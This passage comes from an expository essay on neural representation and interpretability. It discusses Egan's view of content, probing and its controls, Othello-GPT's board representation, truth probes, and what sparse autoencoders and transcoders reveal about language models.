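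The theory also includes the steps and structures that compute the function, and facts about what the states reliably correlate with in normal surroundings. Egan thinks such a theory is enough to explain when the system succeeds and when it fails. Saying that *a* represents the first pair as different adds the gloss, which connects the mathematics to the ability we wanted to explain and helps us keep track of what is going on. Early in a project, the gloss can also stand in for a mechanism that nobody has found yet.

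Egan argues that content would belong to the theory proper only if it were essential to the states in question and if some natural relation fixed it, independently of anyone's interests. She thinks it meets neither requirement. For the first, suppose that we connect the inputs of the electronic matching network to sensors that show whether each of four rooms is warm or cold. The circuit computes the same function by the same mechanism as before, but the content of *a* is now a difference in temperature between two rooms. As for the second, Egan thinks that the frog's state has no single correct content. "Fly" is the best choice if we are explaining how the frog fits into its environment, but "small dark moving thing" may be better if we are explaining how its eyes work. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) similarly suggests that neuroscientists need talk of representation to justify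 concentrating on distant causes, such as a face, and ignoring all the steps in between.

Egan argues that nothing in nature selects one content over its rivals. Unlike the claim that a network is only arithmetic, her argument doesn't infer that content is missing because a lower-level description leaves it out. She makes the argument about brains, so a critic can't use it to deny that networks have real representations while granting that brains do. Her theory proper includes the correlations between internal states and the world, so she accepts much of what Harding and Yetman require, but it doesn't single out one correlated property as *the* content.

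Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts both of Egan's requirements and argues that at least some research meets them. His example is a 2017 study of face recognition by Le Chang and Doris Tsao, who recorded from cells in macaque brains and described faces as points in a space with many dimensions. Each cell responded to a face's position along one direction in this space and hardly at all to differences at right angles to it. Heemskerk argues that Chang and Tsao distinguish the states by what they are about, and that a change in content would change what the system does or how it does it. He also argues that the content was not up to the researchers, because it depended on which differences the system could detect and decode.

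This is a good reply when the rival contents apply to different inputs. If a cell ignores every change to a face except one, "face" is too broad a content for it, whatever the researchers prefer. The reply doesn't help when the rivals apply to exactly the same inputs. Replacing "the first pair differs" with "the first pair contains an odd number of ones" changes nothing that the matching network detects, decodes or does. Egan can say that we prefer the first description because we borrowed the task from Premack's work on abstract thought. So I expect Heemskerk to be right about some features of large networks and Egan about others, and we can find out which is right about a particular feature by looking for inputs that fit one candidate content but not the other.

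In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies challenge Egan by asking how scientists find the vehicles. Researchers pick out the relevant signals in a brain by looking for activity that correlates with something they already have in mind, such as a cue or a movement. They may then revise their view of the vehicle, the content or both. Mace and Roskies argue that if vehicles are real and we can't identify them without assigning contents, it seems arbitrary to exclude the contents from the theory. They suspect that Egan will have to become either a realist about both or a pragmatist about both.

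Their description fits much work on neural networks, where researchers often start with a concept and search for a direction that matches it. But how researchers find a direction doesn't settle what is in the network, and Mace and Roskies allow that a finished theory might not need content. In the matching network, we can pick out the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) without the idea of a differing pair, because the next layer adds h₁ and h₂ with exactly those weights. In a large model, thousands of later neurons read from the same layer with different weights, so the wiring may not single out one direction as clearly.

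### A deliberately loose word

Perhaps nobody should try to settle the definition of representation yet. In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa argue that neuroscientists are right to use the word loosely until they know what a good explanation of perception or memory will look like. Cells in the retina respond to pressure as well as light, which is why you see spots of light when you press on your closed eyes. Neuroscientists say that these cells represent light, not pressure, because they want to explain vision. For other abilities, it is still unclear which brain states matter, which properties of the world they relate to, or even exactly what the ability is. A strict definition might rule out the right answer in advance. But Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa don't accept every use of the word, and they object to using it merely to make a result sound more important.

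In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond puts off the question of what representation is and asks how the concept helps scientists. Someone who found a strange computer on a beach would probably try to understand it by treating its states as numbers or truth values and checking whether its causes and effects matched the relationships among those values. Historians did something like this with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device whose gears track the sun and moon. They learned how it worked by asking which astronomical relationships its parts represented, and Richmond thinks they could do so without deciding whether the gears represent the moon in a philosopher's sense.

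Using the word "representation" loosely is useful for exploring a network but much less so for arguing about whether the network has representations at all, because an engineer and a critic can mean different things by the word, give opposite answers, and both be right.

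## What a probe shows

Researchers who suspect that a neural network represents some property usually start with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the network's internal activity. A successful probe is evidence for the first of Harding's three conditions, that a state carries information about the property. Researchers need further tests to find out whether the network uses that information and whether it can misrepresent the property.

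### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations h at one layer, and labels each input with the right answer, such as 1 if the first pair differs and 0 if it doesn't. A linear probe turns the activations into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + c

Training adjusts the probe's weights w and constant c to bring its probabilities close to the labels, without changing the network. The researcher then tests the probe on new inputs and counts how often p falls on the right side of 0.5. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of a network that plays a board game, classifies linear probes as supervised because someone has to choose the property in advance and supply the labels.

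Suppose a probe on the hidden layer of the small matching network ends up with weights (4, 4, 0, 0) and constant −2. The input (1, 0, 0, 1) produces the activations (1, 0, 0, 1), so s = 4 − 2 = 2 and p = 0.88. The input (1, 1, 0, 1) produces (0, 0, 0, 1), so s = −2 and p = 0.12. The probe classifies both of these inputs and the other fourteen correctly. A linear probe on the raw inputs can classify at most twelve of the sixteen correctly, because for each second pair it must misclassify at least one of the four possible first pairs.

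A nonlinear probe has its own hidden layer. Given the raw inputs, it could compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), add them, and get all sixteen right. But it would do so by rebuilding the network's first layer, so we would learn nothing about the network.

### Why decoding is cheap

The network computes each layer from the input, so anyone who has the input can work out the activations and make any guess that the activations allow. The activations h therefore can't carry more information about a property z than the input x does:

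I(h; z) ≤ I(x; z)

This is the data-processing inequality. According to Garg's *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applied it to probes. In the matching network, the hidden layer keeps the whole bit of information about whether the first pair differs, but the output carries none of it, because y is 0 half the time either way.

A representation must do more than carry information; otherwise, the best representation of what is in a photograph would be its pixels. A layer can put that information in a more convenient format. A linear probe tests whether a later neuron could read a property from the layer by weighting and adding, so its success is more informative than that of a large nonlinear probe. But the property may have been nearly as easy to read from the input.

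### Controls

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two scores selectivity.

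| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only a tenth of a percentage point more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it memorised far more. Cutting it from 1,000 hidden units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Training on fewer sentences also improved selectivity for parts of speech, but dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably help.

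Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 per cent against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that this may be because the first layer makes it easier to identify words. If so, the random-tag score depends on the layer as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control for a similar reason. Its own method scored 74 per cent on random tags, which made it look unselective, but its other tests indicated the opposite.

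The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to show that activations genuinely encode the property. That is fair if "encode" means only that a probe can decode the property more easily than arbitrary labels for the same words, but high selectivity doesn't show that the network uses the property.

Researchers now design controls for the specific shortcuts a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of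 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Another common control applies the same probe to a network with random weights. Garg cites earlier studies in which probes of such networks reached high accuracy, since scrambling an input doesn't necessarily destroy the information in it. Only the improvement over the random network is a sign of something learned.

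Garg's own control leaves the network out altogether. It trains simple classifiers on a plain description of the input and treats their best score as a floor. The ceiling is the best score that the full input could support, and the result is the share of the gap that the probe closes:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to a 2024 study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who decoded the coordinates of places from the activations of Llama 2, a family of language models. For places around the world, a predictor that uses only the letter combinations in their names scores 0.61, where 1 is perfect, and the probe on the largest model scores 0.91. With a ceiling of 1, U is 0.30 / 0.39, or 0.77. For places in New York City, the floor from letter combinations is 0.33 and the probe scores 0.36, which could be due to borough names and street numbers. The evidence that the model has learned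 a map of the world is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it has learned one of New York.

### Subject–verb agreement

None of these controls tests whether a network uses what a probe finds. In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner use the example of grammatical number to explain how researchers could test for this and then for misrepresentation. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" should prefer "are" to "is", because the verb agrees with "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet".

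The researchers first train a probe to predict whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural from the activations at one layer. If the probe predicts this well on new sentences, the activations meet the information condition.

They then erase the number and see whether agreement fails. One way is to remove whatever part of the activations lies along the probe's direction w:

h′ = h − [(w·h) / (w·w)] w

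Here w·h is the sum of the products of the matching entries of w and h. A new probe may still decode the number along another direction, so the researchers repeat the step with new probes until no linear probe can decode it.

Erasing a direction can separate what a layer carries from what the network uses, as the small matching network shows. For the activations (1, 0, 0, 1) and the direction (1, 1, 0, 0), w·h is 1 and w·w is 2, so h′ = (½, −½, 0, 1). Then *a* falls from 1 to 0 and the answer is wrong. With this direction erased, the network gets only eight of the sixteen inputs right. The layer also carries the order of the first pair, which the network doesn't use. Erasing the direction for that order, (1, −1, 0, 0), turns the same activations into (½, ½, 0, 1). This leaves *a* at 1, and the output doesn't change for any of the sixteen inputs.

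According to Millière and Buckner, Lasri and colleagues found in 2022 that erasing grammatical number in real language models impaired agreement. This is evidence that the use condition is met. However, erasing can also push the activations into a state that no input would produce, such as the −½ above, which a ReLU never outputs, and the model might fail for that reason alone. It therefore helps to check that the model's other abilities survive and that erasing an unrelated direction does less damage.

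Researchers can next examine the model's mistakes. Suppose it writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe reads the state as singular, the state was right and something went wrong later. If the probe reads it as plural, the wrong value may have caused the wrong verb. The researchers can test this by changing only that value to singular. If the verb becomes singular, Millière and Buckner count that as defeasible evidence that the model had misrepresented the number. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (2024), they describe a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues improved a model's agreement by adjusting its activations in much this way. Without the probe's reading, the correction would be weak evidence, because a large enough change towards "singular" might fix the verb even if the original fault lay elsewhere.

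These experiments depend on an assumed standard of correctness, as Millière and Buckner acknowledge. We call the value "plural" wrong because we assume the state is about the subject. If it is about the nearest noun, then "plural" is correct for "The key to the cabinets", and the model's mistake is relying on that state. We have some reason to think the state is about the subject, because a model that always followed the nearest noun would have made many bad predictions in training.

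It is harder to rule out that the state means "a plural verb comes next", because plural subjects nearly always take plural verbs in the present tense. Researchers could test this in the past tense, where "fell" follows both "the key" and "the keys". If changing the state in such a sentence turned a later "they" into "it", it would be hard to argue that the state was only about the verb.

### The board in Othello-GPT

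Grammatical number is a fact about language, and critics often doubt that a model trained on text can represent anything beyond language. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for a simple world that they could describe completely, and chose the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs trapped in a line between two of their own.

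Othello-GPT is a network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, with no board, colours or rules. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. For a version trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible openings, the figure was still only 0.02 per cent, so the network can't simply have memorised games.

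Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square on the board was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent error rate on an untrained copy of the network. Nonlinear probes were wrong as little as 1.7 per cent of the time on the trained network and at least 25 per cent of the time on the untrained one. They concluded that the network represents the board in a nonlinear form.

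A critic could reply that the probe, rather than the network, worked out the board. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a powerful probe might recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules in its own training, and compute the board from these. The poor results on the untrained network count against this, though not decisively, since the moves may have been harder to recover there.

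Editing the network's activations provides a better reply. Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case, against 2.68 without the edits. For boards that no legal game could reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The probe guided the edits, but the rest of the network produced the predictions that fit the edited board. The edits had to cover several layers because a later layer could restore the disc's original colour.

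### From "black or white" to "mine or yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With these labels, the best accuracy of a linear probe rose from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

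The small matching network helps to explain why. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. So on an occupied square, "black" is true exactly when "mine" and "black to move" are both true or both false. This is again the problem of telling like pairs from unlike ones, which a nonlinear probe can solve but a weighted sum of "mine" and "black to move" cannot. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the nonlinear probe computed the board, and this now looks partly right. The network kept track of the discs, but the probe may well have done the last step of turning "mine" and "yours" into colours.

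Garg's floor, a classifier that knows who placed each disc but ignores flips, supports this account. When squares are labelled black or white, the floor gets 80 per cent of them right, compared with 74 per cent for the linear probe in the same study. When they are labelled mine or theirs, the floor gets 81 per cent and the linear probe gets 99 per cent, closing 92 per cent of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy.

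In hindsight, the second set of labels is the natural one. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's, and that the network must predict moves for each player in turn. Nanda and colleagues also found that some of the network's attention heads, which gather information from earlier moves, draw only on one player's moves.

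Editing a single position can't show whether "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours" are the better labels, because turning a black disc white also turns "mine" into "yours" or the reverse. The edits by Li and colleagues worked although they were in terms of black and white. Their method calculated a new adjustment for each case, so it could push in opposite directions depending on whose turn it was. Nanda and colleagues instead added a fixed direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and averaged 0.10 errors. A fixed push towards "mine" makes a disc black on black's turn and white on white's turn, so the success of their method favours the "mine" and "yours" labels.

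In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and matched their internal states to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, without using labelled examples. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) notes that separate probes do not capture the distinction between squares and colours as concepts, and looks for the structure the probes share.

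Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes decodable. It may use simpler methods when the board is nearly full. Yet editing the board state in the network's activations late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors against a baseline of 1.988. Some researchers instead describe the network as a collection of local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for such rules in single neurons, but it also uses board probes to help check them.

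These results are much better evidence that the network carries and uses information than that it can misrepresent. Forced passes might be a good place to look for misrepresentation. A player with no legal move has to pass, and the list of moves doesn't mark the pass. In Garg's tests, Othello-GPT chose a legal move 99.94 per cent of the time overall but 98.67 per cent of the time after a pass. If the probe showed the two players' discs swapped when the network chose an illegal move, and swapping them back produced legal moves, it would be natural to say that the network had mistaken whose turn it was.

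### Probes for truth and belief

Researchers have used the same method to investigate whether language models represent statements as true. They record a model's activations for labelled statements such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and train a probe to separate the true ones from the false ones.

The choice of statements matters a great deal. Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2024 that some truth probes did worse than chance on the negations of statements they had classified well. This could happen if a probe detects whether a city and a country go together. Such a probe will accept "Paris is in France", but it will also accept "Paris is not in France" and reject "Paris is not in Japan".

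*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reports an explanation proposed by Bürger and colleagues, who think that models have two truth directions, a general one and one that depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negative. Suppose that activity along the general direction is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and that activity along the other direction is the same for affirmative statements but has the opposite sign for negative ones. Someone who trains a probe only on affirmative statements can't tell the two directions apart. A probe that gave the general direction a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 2 would score 1 + 2 = 3 for a true affirmative statement but 1 − 2 = −1 for a true negative one, so it would get every negative statement wrong.

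Training probes on both affirmative and negated statements should fix this, and Garg's review of Marks and Tegmark's published probes suggests that it does. Probes trained only on affirmative statements about cities scored 75 per cent on the negated versions for one model and 37 per cent for a larger one. Probes trained on both kinds scored 96 and 99 per cent on negated statements about a different subject, Spanish translations. A classifier given only the wording of those statements performed at chance.

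Even a probe that handles negation may be tracking something close to truth, such as what experts widely believe. Friedman and Duede compare this with the Othello labels, where choosing a different concept gave very different results. Truth is harder to test because the alternative concepts are less clear-cut and agree with it on most statements likely to be in a training set. To tell them apart, researchers would need true statements that experts reject, which are inherently hard to label.

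Belief requires more than a state that tracks truth. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a belief-like state should be accurate, fit coherently with others, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the model does. Friedman and Duede think that recent work has gone some way towards meeting the conditions of accuracy and uniformity across subjects, but they cite doubts about whether models use the states. They also point out that a model might merely accept a statement, treating it as good enough to act on. A barrister, for example, can accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial without believing it.

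People's beliefs should respond to evidence, while what they accept may also vary with the stakes. So researchers could change the stakes in a prompt, keep the evidence the same, and see whether the probed state changes. Friedman and Duede think that designing suitable examples would be a research project in itself, and that observing behaviour in many contexts answers such questions better than probing alone.

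### Does a probe find a structure or make one?

There is a good case that probes create the structures they seem to detect. A researcher chooses the concept and labels the examples, and training produces a classifier that is not part of the network. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) likewise stresses that probes and edits are tools people use to test their own hypotheses. For a year, the published evidence suggested that Othello-GPT encoded the board nonlinearly in terms of black and white pieces, largely because people see the game in those terms. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

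There is also a good case that probes detect something the network has learned. Nanda and colleagues' linear probes were right 99.6 per cent of the time on the trained network and at most 37 per cent on a randomly initialised one. Li and colleagues' linear probes reached about 73 per cent on their untrained network, which is still far below 99.6. Adding a fixed direction to the activations can also make the network predict the moves that are legal on a different board, which no choice of labels could guarantee.

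For Othello-GPT, the second answer is better. The researchers made the probe and chose the words "mine" and "yours", but they could not choose whether the network would respond to the edits. The first answer is right about a probe that nobody has followed up with an intervention, particularly if the probe is nonlinear or was trained on a narrow set of examples.

However, interventions can't settle every choice of labels. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates the force of gravity and has a neuron whose activity is the square of the distance between two objects. We could say that the neuron represents distance nonlinearly or squared distance linearly. Whether a black piece is "mine" depends on whose turn it is, but nobody can change a distance without changing its square, so we couldn't choose between the two descriptions by editing the neuron.

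## What sparse features show

A probe can find only properties a researcher thinks to look for. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit by breaking a network's activity into thousands or millions of directions, and people work out afterwards what each direction tracks. The method still depends on a hypothesis about how networks store features, so it may not fully answer the worry that researchers project their own concepts onto networks.

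### Three features in two dimensions

That hypothesis is superposition, in which features outnumber neurons and their directions overlap. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, so that its activation space is a plane, but has to carry three features. Three directions can't all be at right angles in a plane, but they can be 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). A later neuron that uses f₁ as its weights receives 1. Neurons that use f₂ and f₃ each receive −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, so the overlap causes no error. If the first two features are both present, the activations add to (0.5, 0.87). The neurons for f₁ and f₂ each receive 0.5 and the neuron for f₃ receives −1, so the readings are weaker but still correct. If all three features are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0), the same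 as when no features are present.

Superposition therefore works only when few features are present at once, and adding more features makes confusion more likely. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular introduction, gives the example of two neurons that represent five concepts, where "dog" and "heart" together might be mistaken for "apple". If the five directions are evenly spaced around a circle, adding the two directions on either side of a third gives a result that points exactly along the third, at 0.62 of its usual strength.

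Real layers have many more dimensions. Activation space in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, has 2,304. Two random directions in a space that large typically overlap by only about 0.02, where 1 would mean they were identical.

### Encoder, code and decoder

If activations are sums of a few feature directions, we can try to recover those directions. We need a list of directions, called a dictionary, that lets us rebuild any activation from only a few entries. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that learns such a dictionary. Researchers run the original network on a large amount of text, record the activations at one layer, and train the autoencoder to reproduce them.

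The encoder turns x into a code z, which has one number for each dictionary entry:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

The code is sparse if most of its numbers are zero on any given input. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its number and adds up the results:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions d to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

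The squared term measures how far the reconstruction is from the original activation, and the other term penalizes the total activity in the code. Researchers choose λ, and a higher value gives a sparser code but a less accurate reconstruction. They also keep each direction at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions.

The penalty matters because many dictionaries can rebuild the same activations. Suppose exactly one feature is present at a time in the two-neuron layer. A dictionary containing f₁, f₂ and f₃ rebuilds every activation perfectly with a total activity of 1. A dictionary that points both ways along each neuron's axis also does so, but it needs a total of 1 for f₁ and 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37 for each of f₂ and f₃, an average of 1.24. Training would favour f₁, f₂ and f₃, even though nobody had supplied those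 directions or any labels.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 entries on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, or 32 entries per dimension. Between 80 and 320 entries were active on a typical token. The entries come without names, so researchers usually ask another language model to read the passages that activate an entry most and describe what those passages have in common.

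### What the dictionaries found

In 2023, two groups trained sparse autoencoders on small language models and found features for such things as DNA sequences and legal terminology. Single neurons seemed much harder to interpret. Cammarata recalls that when researchers rated neurons in a one-layer model that year, the median score was 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron.

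The following year, Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. According to *i am the golden gate bridge*, a LessWrong post about the work, the features respond to the same concept across languages and in images as well as text. To turn a feature up, researchers set its value in the sparse code high, decode the result back into activations, and let the model continue from there. When they did this with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

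This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because nobody trained the autoencoder to detect bridges and the direction affects what the model writes. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because the researchers pushed the feature far beyond its usual range. Their choices of layer, dictionary size and λ also still matter.

More recent work has found features that few people would have thought to probe for. In 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond at particular character positions in a line of text and together let the model predict where the line should break.

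Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested 1,500 common two-word phrases. They used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict the output of a block of neurons from its input instead of rebuilding one layer's activity. For each phrase, they took the dictionary entry that detected it best and looked at the text that activated that entry most strongly. The entry responded to the phrase itself for 75.6 per cent of the phrases. The same test on single neurons gave a figure close to zero.

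They also found that Gemma 3 4B has no neuron that responds only to "red". Three neurons respond to red among other things, while some transcoder entries combine two to four neurons and respond to red alone. They call this preliminary evidence that dictionaries can separate meanings that are mixed together in single neurons.

Sparse features are awkward to use in practice because even a short transcript can activate thousands or millions of them, and many track syntax or particular words. Anthropic still used groups of them in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

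### Random networks and random dictionaries

An entry can have a clear and accurate description even if the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with their weights replaced by random numbers. As a control, they also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word.

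A language model then described 100 entries from each dictionary and used the descriptions to judge which marked words would activate each entry. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in small models, which may explain why the 2023 work on a one-layer model found that such scores distinguished trained networks from random ones.

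A network with random weights still produces a distinctive pattern of activity whenever the word "serendipitous" appears. An autoencoder feature that tracks this pattern can be accurately described as "the word serendipitous", but it tracks information that was already in the input. Heap and colleagues suggest that autoencoders may do well on random language models because text itself consists of rare items that correspond to meanings. Chess games are different because a knight fork needn't be rare. An earlier study found that autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones.

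Heap and colleagues found one clear effect of training that the usual scores do not reflect. In trained models, entries from later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as we would expect if they tracked more abstract properties. In random models, most entries responded to one or a few words, whatever the layer's depth.

Those scores can't detect misrepresentation either. If an entry labelled "bridges" becomes active in a passage about tunnels, the label loses points, because the scoring counts every mismatch as an error in the label. Harding's third condition, however, requires that the network itself could be wrong.

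Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders recover the correct dictionary of directions. They made artificial activations in 100 dimensions by adding together about 20 directions at a time from a known list of 3,200. They trained four autoencoder designs with the correct number of entries and the correct sparsity. When every direction was equally common, the TopK design, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active entries, recovered 99.9 per cent of the list. Another design accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the activations but recovered only 3 directions.

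When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. An accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the dictionary is the right one.

In one version of a second experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues forced each of the autoencoder's directions to stay close to a random starting point. This autoencoder scored almost as well as ordinary ones on descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly better on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). The editing test checks whether swapping some numbers in the autoencoder's code can make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating Parisians as French speakers.

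However, this baseline is only partly random, because training could move each direction until its overlap with its starting point fell to 0.8. A direction at that limit can overlap by 0.6 with another direction at right angles to the starting point, which is nearly thirty times the typical overlap between random directions in this model. With completely random directions, the share of variation that the dictionary accounted for fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell to about 0.6.

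One score was nearly the same for learned and random directions. With either, a single well-chosen entry could classify texts by topic, sentiment and so on with an accuracy of about 0.70. With tens of thousands of entries to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method, and that seems right.

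### Dictionaries that disagree

Two dictionaries for the same layer often contain different entries. A small dictionary might have one entry for legal language where a larger one has separate entries for contracts, statutes and court judgments. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it raises the question of which dictionary lists the network's real features.

Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved entries from large dictionaries into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Others could only replace existing entries. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a large dictionary and found that many were combinations of more basic ones. An entry for Einstein, for example, broke down into entries for scientists, Germany and famous people.

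The loss penalises total activity, which helps explain such results. Suppose that a network adds one direction for "starts with S" and another, at right angles, for the word "short". A dictionary with a separate entry for each direction would need a total activity of 1 + 1 = 2 whenever "short" appears. A single entry pointing halfway between them would need √2, or about 1.41, and would reconstruct the activation equally well. Training therefore favours a combined entry for "short", and the "starts with S" entry stays inactive on that word. Researchers call this feature absorption. The gap comes from the penalty, so it does not show that the network failed to detect the S.

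Even dictionaries of the same size vary in their entries. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting points and counted the entries that appeared in both. They also counted how many of these shared entries closely matched a single neuron in what activated them and what they added to the output.

| Entries in each dictionary | Entries found in both | Of these, entries that match a neuron |
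| --- | --- | --- |
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

A dictionary about thirty times as large had little more than twice as many stable entries. Even the largest dictionary had only about as many stable entries as the layer has neurons, which is 20,480 if we count positive and negative activity separately.

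### Comparisons with simpler methods

If a dictionary contained the network's own concepts, we might expect it to help with practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with ordinary linear probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, including some with few examples or unreliable labels, and found no advantage for the autoencoders. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests that year, linear probes did better than sparse features, especially on kinds of request not in the training data. The team made work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

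These are good reasons to use a probe when you know what you want to detect and have labelled examples. They are less relevant to whether the dictionary's entries are real features, because the tests measure whether the entries match concepts that researchers chose. A network might divide up harmful requests differently from the people who labelled them.

Success at such tests is also hard to interpret. In the experiment with two-word phrases, the best neurons separated text containing the phrase from other text almost perfectly, scoring 0.988 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet those neurons nearly always responded most strongly to something else. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats concepts as sets of data points and shows that searching for the unit that best matches a concept and searching for the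 concept that best describes a unit can give different answers. For example, the best available detector of "ice cream" can be a unit that a quite different concept describes better.

### The return to single neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata re-examined the evidence that had made superposition popular. In a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019, a car detector seemed to spread its output across several unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination. When the model is given newer design improvements but keeps the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer become easy to interpret.

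Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that many neurons that seem to detect unrelated things first detected one thing and then came to detect others related to it. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

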